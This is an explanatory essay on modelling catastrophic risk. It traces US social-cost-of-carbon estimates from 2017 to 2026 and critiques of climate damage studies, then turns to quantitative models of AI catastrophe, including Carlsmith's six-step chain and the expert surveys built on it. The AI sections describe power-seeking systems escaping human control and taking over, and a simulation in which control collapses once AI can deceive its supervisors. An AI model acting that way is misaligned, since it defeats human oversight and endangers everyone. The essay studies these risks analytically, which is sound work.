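How much loss to add for tipping points is disputed. An average loss of 1% corresponds to a 4% chance of losing a quarter of world income, but the median answer in Howard and Sylvan's survey was a 10% chance. Part of the gap may arise because people tend to overstate small probabilities. The rest may arise because Dietz, Rising and colleagues added up the effects of methane, ice and rainfall, while economists answering the survey could also have been thinking of wars and failed states, for which nobody had a model to add.

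## 2017 to 2026: New damage estimates and what governments did with them

In January 2017 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised the US government on how to rebuild its estimates of the social cost of carbon (SCC). It recommended first estimating the effects on farming, deaths, coasts and energy use, and leaving abrupt and catastrophic damage for later.

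The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) judged the damage functions of DICE, PAGE and FUND by their scientific basis, their treatment of uncertainty and their transparency. None fully passed all three tests. Even with the code and the published papers, the committee could not work out with confidence how the modellers had set the damage in DICE and FUND. It also found that the modellers had borrowed from one another. Hope had set the ordinary economic damage in PAGE from a review of four models, one of which was an earlier version of PAGE. An average of the three models therefore holds less independent information than it appears to, which is a milder form of Pindyck's charge of circularity.

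The committee wanted separate modules for population and emissions, climate, damage and discounting, so that specialists could replace one without changing the others. It left thresholds for later because nobody knew whether crossing one would do significant damage. It also advised against estimating the world's total damage directly, including through surveys like Pindyck's, because nobody can trace such a figure to particular kinds of harm. It suggested studying catastrophe through more research and narrower surveys on the likelihood of particular tipping points.

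### From $50 to $7 and back

Two months later President Trump disbanded the Interagency Working Group and withdrew its estimates. According to the GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by Congress's auditors, his administration kept the same three models but changed two inputs. The new estimates counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, a $100 loss a century from now is worth about 12 cents today.

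| Official American value | Tonne emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency group, until 2017 | $50 | 3% | World |
| First Trump administration | $7 | 3% | United States |
| Biden administration, interim | $51 | 3% | World |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | $190 | 2% at first | World |
| Second Trump administration | None | – | – |

(The first two figures are in 2018 dollars and the last in 2020 dollars.)

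A government may reasonably ask what a rule does for its own citizens, but the models were poorly suited to answering this because they left out many of the ways damage abroad affects Americans. The omission matters most for catastrophes, because a war or a collapse of trade on another continent adds nothing to a domestic estimate unless the modeller has included its effects on the United States. And if every country counted only the damage to itself, each would ignore most of the harm from its emissions.

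The auditors also found that no federal body was responsible for acting on the Academies' advice. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, took up the work instead. In January 2021 President Biden revived the working group, which went back to its old values, adjusted for inflation, while it prepared new ones.

### How the EPA reached $190

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished first. Its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced DICE, PAGE and FUND with three new sets of damage estimates, all run with the same projections of population, emissions and climate up to 2300. The Climate Impact Lab built the first, DSCIM, from data on small regions. The second, GIVE, came out of work at Resources for the Future and estimates damage country by country. The third is a curve from Howard and Sterner's review of damage studies.

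With a discount rate that starts at 2%, the three give $190, $190 and $200 for a tonne emitted in 2020, which the EPA averaged to get $190. The EPA's average is $120 if the rate starts at 2.5% and $340 if it starts at 1.5%.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. These are the parts of the estimate for a tonne emitted in 2030:

| | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
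| Labour productivity | $47 | Not included |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total | $233 | $219 |

(The DSCIM items add up to $229.)

The similar totals from GIVE and DSCIM do not confirm each other, because their estimates for farming differ by a factor of 25. GIVE's total would be $120 if it used DSCIM's figure for agriculture. Some critics think the lower farm figure is closer to the truth. GIVE's farm losses come from Moore and colleagues' analysis of 1,010 crop-yield estimates. In 2025 the economist Ross McKitrick redid that analysis, adding records they had dropped because of missing data, and found no fall in average yields even with strong warming. He concluded that farming gives no reason to raise the SCC.

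New evidence about damage also explains only a minority of the increase from $51 to $190 a tonne. The EPA cites a test in which the team behind GIVE replaced the model's damage functions with the old one from DICE-2016. The estimate was $152 a tonne, against $185 with GIVE's own damages. Most of the increase therefore comes from changes to the discount rate, the projections and the climate model. Mondaq, a legal publisher, likewise attributed the rise largely to the lower discount rate and updated science.

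### Catastrophe drops out of the number

The EPA left out Howard and Sterner's separate term for catastrophic damage because it depended on five older studies that lacked both data and an explicit model of how a catastrophe would happen. The agency also declined to add Nordhaus's 25% adjustment for omitted damage. Its climate model captures a few feedbacks, such as the loss of Arctic sea ice, but not the release of methane from the sea bed. The damage estimates also exclude migration, armed conflict and state collapse.

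The older official figures made some allowance for catastrophe, as an averaged loss in DICE and a random disaster in PAGE. The $190 figure includes nothing comparable. The EPA in effect accepted Pindyck's complaint that modellers had made these numbers up, and it removed them. It acknowledged that omitting a kind of damage amounts to valuing it at zero, and that the true cost was therefore probably higher. Adding the average increase of about 25% that Dietz, Rising and colleagues found for eight tipping points would bring the figure to about $237.

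In one respect the EPA took risk more seriously than the working group had. The group had used fixed discount rates, whereas the EPA calculated

SCC = average over all draws of Σ Dₜ × e^(−δt) × (cₜ/c₀)^(−η)

where Dₜ is the extra damage per tonne in year t and cₜ is consumption per person in that year. If consumption halves in one of the draws, each dollar lost there counts 2^η times as much as a dollar today.

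The EPA set η between about 1 and 1.45 to match interest rates, which gives a weight between 2 and 2.7. It conceded that evidence on how people treat risk supports values of η between 2 and 10. An η of 4 would give a weight of 16. Whatever the weight, the estimate omits any disaster that appears in none of the draws.

In the EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), reviewer Maureen Cropper called the work "a huge advance" and confirmed that it met all of the Academies' short-term recommendations. She had co-chaired the committee that wrote them. The committee had not yet asked the EPA to account for catastrophe.

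### No number at all

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again. His order, *Unleashing American Energy*, called the SCC logically deficient and poorly grounded in empirical science, and told the EPA to consider eliminating it from regulation and permits. In May the White House budget office instructed agencies not to use the SCC unless a statute plainly required it.

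The administration then began withdrawing the rules themselves. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health, which was the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. It later repealed the carbon standards for power plants (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Cruel Disregard for People’s Health*). *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* (Zycher 2026) reports that in October the administration announced it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane from oil and gas production. The EPA had prepared its $190 estimate for those limits.

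The EPA estimates that ending the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles will save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the cost of the repeal at more than $700 billion over the next 25 years.

The EPA has extended the argument from uncertainty to ordinary air pollution. In January 2026 it stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by cutting fine particles and ozone, Hirji reported in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. It said its old figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It continued to count the costs to industry. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, replied that the agency could publish a range instead.

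The Mondaq article *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) makes the fair point that Congress told the EPA to set air pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health. Dropping the health figures therefore doesn't abolish the standards, but it does affect how officials and the public compare rules.

Pindyck had made nearly the same complaint about precision, but he never drew this conclusion. The EPA noted in 2023 that he had consistently supported updating the government's estimates instead of abandoning them. Metcalf and Stock warned that an agency that finds the harm too uncertain to price ends up treating it as zero, and they have proved right.

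### Did the models tell policymakers anything?

Between 2017 and 2021 the official US social cost of carbon went from $50 to $7 and back to $51 without any change in the models. Presidents changed it by deciding whose losses to count. So for the largest changes in the US figure, policymakers learned from the models only what followed from decisions they had already made, much as Pindyck had said.

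That was still useful to know. A reader of the 2020 figures could see that counting only American losses removed 86% of the value. The newer work also produced findings that had not been built in as assumptions. In both DSCIM and GIVE, deaths account for more of the harm than anything else, whereas health was one of the smallest items in Nordhaus and Boyer's total. California, Minnesota and New York had adopted estimates of the SCC by 2020, and GAO found that the states it studied had based theirs largely on the federal working group's.

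The record on catastrophe is much more limited. The working group relayed the modellers' guesses about it and the EPA deleted them, but neither had evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Britain sets a target first

British officials stopped using the SCC in 2009. Until then they had used a price of about £25 a tonne, derived from the Stern Review. They now estimate the cost of meeting the emissions limits in the Climate Change Act of 2008 instead. France takes a similar approach, while Canada and Germany were still using the SCC when GAO compared them.

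Suppose the target requires cuts of 100 million tonnes. Insulation can deliver 60 million at up to £40 a tonne, heat pumps another 30 million at up to £120, and the last 10 million cost £240 a tonne. Officials then value every tonne at £240. If a new road adds a tonne of emissions, somebody else has to cut an extra tonne at £240, so the road's promoters have to include that amount in its costs.

The method requires a climate model to connect emissions with temperature, a projection of emissions without new policy, and a detailed energy model to find the cost of the last emissions cut needed to meet the target. It does not require a damage function or a discount rate for the distant future. The resulting figure can be high. After Parliament tightened the target to net zero emissions by 2050, officials raised the central value for 2020 to £241 a tonne (roughly $310), with a range of 50% above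 and below.

But £241 is the cost of making the last cuts needed to meet the target, not an estimate of the harm a tonne does. If engineers found a way to make those cuts for £150, the official value would fall to £150, although a tonne would do as much damage as before. The EPA made this objection in 2023, saying that the cost of meeting a target helps in choosing the cheapest policy but cannot replace a value for damage in a cost-benefit analysis.

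Parliament also has to choose the target, and the British system can take account of the danger of catastrophe only at that point. Members of Parliament can weigh risks that no modeller has put into an equation, as Ackerman and colleagues had recommended. Politicians can also change their minds, and the Conservative Party, whose government adopted the net zero target, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act.

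### Larger losses from past weather

In 2024, the year after the EPA finished its estimate, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig published the working paper *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*. They estimated from historical data that 1°C of global warming lowers world GDP by 12%, about six times as much as earlier studies implied, and they put the SCC at $1,056 a tonne.

The difference arises because Bilal and Känzig used global rather than local temperature. Earlier studies compared hot and cool years within each country and usually removed anything that affected all countries in the same year. This sensibly excludes a worldwide recession, but it also excludes the effects of a hot year for the planet as a whole. Bilal and Känzig included those effects, and found that global temperature is much more closely linked than local temperature to extreme heat, storms and heavy rain.

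The drawback of this approach is its small sample. It has one global observation per year, over a few dozen years of good economic data, whereas country-level studies have thousands of combinations of country and year. An oil crisis or a financial crash that coincides with a warm year can distort the result. The natural swings in global temperature are also only a tenth or two of a degree, so the 12% is a small effect scaled up to a full degree.

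### The retracted *Nature* study

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research instead used as many places as possible, combining 40 years of temperature and rainfall data with economic records for some 1,600 regions. In April 2024 they reported in *Nature* that past emissions had already committed the world to an income loss of 19% by 2049, or $38 trillion a year. By 2100 the loss could reach 62%. The countries least responsible for climate change would lose 60% more than richer ones, according to the Potsdam Institute.

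The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, soon based its new estimates of economic damage on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. Banks and supervisors use the network's scenarios to test whether lenders could survive climate losses.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. The first pointed out that the estimated loss of 62% in 2100 was about three times as high as similar earlier estimates, and traced the excess to anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*, report that the faulty figures covered only 1995 to 1999, but that removing Uzbekistan lowered the estimated loss to 23%.

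One country can have this effect because a standard regression does not reduce the weight of extreme figures. A region whose recorded output is wrong by 50% shifts the result ten times as much as a similar region whose output is wrong by 5%. The projection then compounds the error. Spread evenly over 76 years, a 62% loss means annual growth is about 1.3 percentage points lower, and a 23% loss means it is 0.3 points lower.

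In the second critique, Christof Schötz, who also works at the Potsdam Institute, argued that the study had understated its uncertainty, and that its results were no longer statistically significant once he corrected this. Regions in the same economy rise and fall together, so they are not independent observations. If ten regions always move in step, they count as one observation, and treating them as ten makes the margin of error about a third as wide as it should be.

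Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and changed their method, which lowered the estimated loss by mid-century from 19% to 17% and widened the range around it. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They plan to submit the new version for review. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the new version still does not account for strong correlations between distant but economically linked regions.

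Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of climate research, objected to the delay and wrote in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025) that *Nature* had known of fatal flaws for more than 18 months. The EDHEC Climate Institute replied to the wider reaction that a dispute over the size of the damage does not remove the threat. The two points are compatible. A loss of 23% by 2100 would still exceed what the standard DICE function gives for 6°C of warming. But the episode also supports the view that the highest recent estimates are inflated, since the retracted paper's most frightening number came largely from five years of bad data.

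### Why past weather cannot show a catastrophe

Even with better data, the Potsdam study would not have been evidence about catastrophe. Pindyck's and Stern's objection to extending estimates from mild warming to 4 or 5°C applies to it too. The data include no loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet or permanent change in the monsoon, and if damage rises abruptly at 3°C of warming, no observation in the data would show it.

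The absence of disasters is also weak evidence. If a worldwide economic catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening in any year, the chance of getting through 60 years without one would be 4.6%. So 60 years without a catastrophe can barely rule out an annual risk of 5%, let alone the 0.1% that would still matter a great deal to policy. Those years would also be evidence about the risk at past temperatures, not at future ones.

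Bilal and Känzig's social cost of carbon is more than five times the EPA's because they find more damage from each degree of warming, not because they found a threshold. A large regression estimate can therefore support a high carbon price without being an estimate of catastrophe.

### Starting from ruin

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have tried working backwards from failure to its possible causes, which they call a reverse stress test. Insurers in Europe have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so their actuaries use this method.

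The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, applied the idea to the climate with scientists from the University of Exeter, including Timothy Lenton. In *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), they criticised the scenarios that financial firms were using, some of which showed only mild losses in a much hotter world. They assumed instead that the economy stops functioning at some level of warming, and drew a damage curve from that point back to the present. From this they expected the world to lose half its GDP sometime between 2070 and 2090. They repeated the figure in *Planetary Solvency* in January 2025, and newspapers reported it widely.

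A reverse stress test suits the question better than a regression does. A pension fund that wants to know what would bankrupt it doesn't need to know the average loss, and the test makes its trustees consider outcomes that an average hides. It also puts the burden of proof on those who assume that growth will continue, as Stern wanted.

The 50% figure, by contrast, follows from the assumption about the temperature at which ruin occurs. Assuming a higher temperature delays the loss by decades, and the actuaries acknowledged that the timing depended on how they set the curve. Their date also requires damage to rise very steeply with temperature. Even in the hottest scenario that climate modellers now use, warming reaches little more than 3°C by 2090, so half of world output would have to be lost at that temperature. Weitzman put that loss at 6°C, and the "high" damage function that Dietz and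 Stern tested reaches it at 4°C.

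## 2023 to 2026: The demand for a mathematical model of AI catastrophe

In May 2023, on the podcast EconTalk, the economist Tyler Cowen invited people who fear that AI will destroy humanity to publish a model of how that would happen. He said he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end" and had concluded that nobody had built one in about 20 years of serious discussion, according to the excerpts in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*. He pointed to COVID and climate change as subjects that do have models, which critics can inspect and researchers can test against data.

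Cowen also had a political reason for asking for a model. According to the podcast summary reprinted in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that people worried about AI are too ready to restrict freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain. Pindyck, by contrast, had wanted an immediate carbon tax despite his low opinion of the climate models.

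### What would count as a model?

The blogger Scott Alexander had already objected to a similar argument of Cowen's. Cowen had written in a blog post that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radically new technology, that extinction is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead. Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, that having no idea what will happen is no reason to expect things to be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, but that would not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% probability would not show that the danger is small, because the length of the list is arbitrary.

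Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. But his rule for total ignorance, to give a statement a 50% probability, has the same flaw as the list of a hundred, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, but he reached that figure by thinking about the question, not by a calculation others could check.

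Others replied that a new kind of event has no past trend to fit a model to. Ten million years ago, the ancestors of humans and the ancestors of ground sloths lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed an ape. An observer could not have learned from records of sloth deaths that the apes' descendants might one day threaten the sloths. The example shows that a danger can be real before anyone can model it. It also implies that nobody could have tested such a model in advance, which was half of what Cowen wanted.

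One reader thought mathematics would make matters worse and called any model at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". Pindyck had said much the same about the precision of climate-economy models.

The most direct reply to Cowen was that models already existed. Economists and AI researchers had published several on how AI might speed up growth, but these do not extend to the harm it might cause. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* does cover catastrophe. It divides the path there into steps and gives each a probability. Cowen would probably not accept this as a model. One commenter expected him to want an economist's model, in which AI companies, regulators and thieves respond to incentives, rather than a set of experts' guesses. Another answered that nobody has a mathematical model of whether the United States and China will fight over Taiwan,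 so governments run war games and ask experts instead. Cowen looked at one reader's small simulation, in which human control over AI improves and then collapses once the systems can deceive their supervisors. He agreed with its builder that it was not real evidence.

### Six steps and six guesses

A project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk turned Carlsmith's report into an interactive model, which it describes in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Anyone can open it in a web browser and enter a probability for each of six steps:

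1. It becomes possible to build AI systems that plan ahead, understand their strategic situation and match or exceed people at important tasks.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that do but still look useful.
4. Some of the power-seeking systems go into use and cause great damage.
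5. People fail to stop them, and they take over completely.
6. The takeover destroys humanity or severely limits its future.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the chance of catastrophe is the product of all six. Carlsmith's own figures give about 5% by 2070. The foundation Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers to review his report and supply their own numbers, and the median of their results is 9.15%. The results vary enormously, and a few reviewers gave no result because they were reluctant to accept the division into these steps.

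None of the six events has a precedent, so every input is an opinion. The project's members say that one expert may give an event a 15% probability and another may give it 80%, a gap that would be very unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

They also let the user weigh the six steps against broader considerations. More intelligent species have often displaced others, which suggests a higher risk. Past predictions of doom have often failed, and forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once warned, which suggests a lower risk. The user rates how much danger each consideration implies and chooses how much weight to give it. These weights are no better supported by data than the probabilities are. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to give these considerations the same weight as the six steps, more than the project's default.

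### How small differences become a factor of ten

A survey in Froolow's earlier essay, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, shows how sensitive such a chain is. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's steps to begin after someone has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. Most of the 42 respondents read forums where AI risk is a common topic, and 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. The table shows their average answers between two sets of invented guesses.

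| Step, if the earlier ones have happened | Lower guesses | Survey average | Higher guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 85% | 97.2% | 99% |
| Safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 55% | 72.8% | 85% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 45% | 62.5% | 75% |
| The AGI gets the power to do great damage | 70% | 85.1% | 95% |
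| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 57.0% | 70% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 70% | 87.2% | 95% |
| All six | 4.1% | 18.7% | 39.9% |

Every guess is within 18 percentage points of the average, but the highest result is almost ten times the lowest. Similarly, cutting each of six probabilities by a third divides their product by about 11, because (2/3)⁶ is about 0.09. Two people who disagree only moderately about every step can therefore reach very different views of the danger.

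A low result does not always mean that catastrophe is unlikely, because this chain counts only systems that escape human control. Someone who lowers the third probability expects more people to use AGI deliberately for mass destruction, but the result still falls.

### Does uncertainty make the risk smaller?

Froolow argues that a single figure such as 18.7% hides the disagreement among respondents. To show it, Froolow used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the number of alien civilisations. Froolow picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, which gives low values much more influence than an ordinary average does, was 1.6%.

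The results cluster at the low end because a high answer cannot make up for a very low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is changed to 10%, the result falls to 0.8%. Raising another to 100%, the highest possible, brings the result back up to only 1.3%.

Froolow presents 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk, but that does not follow. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean is 2%, but a person who doesn't know which is true faces a risk of about 20%, the ordinary average, and should decide what precautions to take on that basis. In Froolow's simulations, the ordinary average remains at perhaps 15%. Similarly, in the interactive model, starting from Carlsmith's 5% and making all six inputs more uncertain lowers the median to about 0.75% but hardly changes the ordinary average.

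The drop in the median also depends on the wording of the question. Carlsmith's chain has six conditions for disaster, so greater uncertainty makes disaster look less likely. Some researchers who think disaster is the default would instead write a chain of six problems that must all be solved for humanity to survive. The same mathematics would then make survival look less likely as uncertainty grows.

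The spread of results is still useful for deciding what to study. If the risk could be either very low or very high, finding out which is very valuable. Froolow recommends research on whether people could contain an AGI that tries to take over, because the answer separated the low-risk results from the high-risk ones fairly well. Froolow does not treat 1.6% as negligible. A person asked to donate bone marrow to a stranger would think hard about a 1.6% chance of dying.

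### When the steps are not independent

Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". One person's conditional probabilities can be multiplied together, because that person can take the earlier steps into account. Multiplying answers from different people is correct only if people's answers to one step are unrelated to their answers to the others. They probably aren't, because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

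Suppose that half the respondents answer 90% to all six questions and the other half answer 50%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives 53% for the first group and 1.6% for the second, so the average is 27%. If an analyst instead mixes the respondents' answers at random, the average falls to 0.7⁶, or 12%. Correlation can therefore change the mean, which uncertainty alone does not. In Froolow's survey, the respondents' direct estimates of the total risk averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from multiplying the steps, and correlated answers may be one reason for the difference.

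The interactive model has the same weakness. The project fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each of the six steps and drew from these distributions independently. Half of the results were below 1%, while the median of the reviewers' own results was 9.15%. Mixing answers from different people probably explains part of the gap.

The events themselves may also be linked. Froolow gives the example of AGI built by copying a human brain, which might be both easier to create and easier to give human values. An analyst should therefore not draw those two probabilities separately.

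The chain also covers only one AGI, and the total risk from many systems could be high even if the risk from each is low. If each of 50 systems carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64%. The risks would not really be independent, since a method of control that works once may work again.

### A model that uses test scores

The best-developed attempt to replace some of these opinions with measurements concerns cybercrime, not extinction. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, researchers from SaferAI and other institutions estimate how much AI adds to the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind,

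expected harm per year = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a successful one. An attack has several stages, such as getting into a network and running hostile software, and P is the product of their probabilities. Small changes multiply here too. If AI raises all four factors by 20%, the harm doubles.

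Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm without AI, using reports from police, government agencies and security companies. They then linked the four factors to two tests of AI systems. One consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The other uses 40 real software flaws. For instance, an expert might have to judge how many more ransomware attacks would succeed if criminals had a system that could solve a particular puzzle.

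The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine answered such questions about ransomware attacks on smaller firms. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons, and then answered again. Getting every estimate for nine kinds of attack this way would have taken too long, so the researchers also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers. The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo analysis, taking all the answers in each run from the same expert. This avoids the mixing that distorts Froolow's simulations.

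The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine cases. A system able to solve every task in both tests would raise it significantly further. AI increased the number and effectiveness of attacks, and neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more.

The size of the increase is much less certain. The human experts agreed far more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert put the number of attackers with AI at only a third of the figure without it. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware case, the humans' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the humans are right, the other eight results are probably too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers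 for decisions. They published them to show experts precisely where they disagree.

### Would Pindyck accept these probabilities?

Pindyck had proposed judging the risk of climate catastrophe directly, from probabilities that a range of experts would accept. The AI models also rely on expert probabilities, but they divide the estimate into steps, which Pindyck wanted to remove. The steps let two people who disagree about the total find which step they disagree on. But they can also make six guesses look like a calculation when the guesses contain no more evidence than a single one would.

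*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends relying on expert opinion because AI risk has few historical precedents, and notes that American nuclear regulators also rely on it. But nuclear engineers also have decades of experience with working reactors. It is hard to find a range of probabilities for AI catastrophe that experts would accept as plausible. In one forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters and AI specialists agreed on many predictions about the technology but still disagreed about the danger after discussing their differences.

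Experts can also be wrong about things researchers can check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity expected AI to match top virology teams at solving laboratory problems only after 2030. Later tests found that AI had already done so. This is a reason to distrust expert forecasts of AI, but it does not show whether experts overestimate or underestimate the chance of catastrophe, because being good at laboratory problems is several steps away from causing a pandemic.

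Pindyck's method does not need an exact probability if the answer is the same across the plausible range. Froolow makes a similar point about AI, that many cheap precautions are worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 10%. Disagreement about the risk matters more for expensive measures, such as giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to make it safer. To evaluate such measures, an economist has to compare the risk with the gains from faster growth, which these probability models leave out.

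### The part that data can test

Cowen's comparison with climate change is only half right. Climate scientists can check how the planet responds to CO2 against physical laws and temperature records, and a modeller who chose a climate sensitivity of 1°C or 10°C would have to explain away that evidence. The economic half of a climate-economy model can't be checked this way at high temperatures. No step in Carlsmith's chain is constrained as climate sensitivity is, so a reviewer can choose 15% or 80% for a step without contradicting any measurement.

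The closest equivalent to a temperature record is the measured ability of AI systems. Forecasting it is harder because no physical law determines how fast it will grow. In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal examined the model behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Its builders assigned about 40% probability to a curve on which the length of task that AI can complete becomes infinite within a couple of years, almost regardless of its current length. This can happen when each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if the first takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time, any number of doublings takes less than 27 months in total. Titotal found that a simpler curve fitted past data equally well but gave drastically different predictions. Economists have the same trouble with damage functions that agree at 2.5°C and diverge at 6°C.

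In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen said the episode vindicated his demand for formal models and peer review. It supports the demand for formal models better than the demand for peer review. Titotal could find the errors because the forecasters had published their model, and no journal was involved. Metcalf and Stock had also defended climate-economy models on the grounds that others can find the errors in a published model.

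The complaint about missing evidence has continued. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose work critics say will destroy the world, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people who fear AI offer no standard argument to respond to. Carlsmith's six steps are at least explicit enough to dispute, but a better forecast of what AI can do would mainly help with the first. Researchers can compare predicted cybercrime losses with actual ones because attacks happen every year, but they cannot check estimates of an AI takeover this way.

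## 2024 to 2026: Economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

The probability models of AI catastrophe leave out what people might gain from AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed the gain against the danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). He assumed that advanced AI speeds up economic growth but carries an extinction hazard, a probability per year that it destroys humanity, and asked how long a society should keep using it.

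### When to stop

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a share g and kills everyone with probability δ. He measures what a person loses by dying as v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v ≤ g

so society should stop when v reaches g/δ.

American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones therefore sets v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, at 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare while they would lose more by dying. The curvature of the utility function, η, determines how fast it rises.

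Jones could not use the utility function from the climate models unchanged. When η is 2, that function gives −1/C, which is negative however much people consume. If being dead counts as zero, extinction would be an improvement. He adds a constant, ū, to make life worth living:

u = ū + C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

He sets today's consumption at 1 and chooses ū so that the value of life, v, is 6 at that level. This makes v equal to 6 + ln C when η is 1, and 7C − 1 when η is 2.

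If AI raises growth to 10% a year and δ is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. If η is 1, ln C has to reach 4, so consumption has to be 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%. If η is 2, v reaches 10 when C is 11/7, or 1.57, which takes four and a half years.

| η | Consumption when society stops | Years of use | Chance of survival |
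|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 96% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 98% |

If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is already less than 6, so society should not use AI at all, whatever η is. The break-even hazard is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones says his two values for δ are "completely made up" and that he chose them to illustrate the trade-off.

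The discount rate, a major source of disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus, has no effect in Jones's model. Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount forever, so discounting shrinks the gain and the loss by the same proportion. The "40 years" therefore measure how intensively people use AI, not elapsed time.

### Accepting a single gamble

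Jones's second model follows the economy over time. Introducing AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, but if people survive, growth is permanently faster. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting instead of guessing the actual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| η | AI raises growth to 10% | Same, and halves the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Same, and halves the death rate |
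|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The third column of figures shows why η matters so much. When η is above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, so even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount to welfare. When η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

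But many of those values are not far above it. The EPA used an η of about 1 to 1.45 for its carbon price. At 1.45, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 11% for growth of 10%, which is between the very different risks in two rows of the table.

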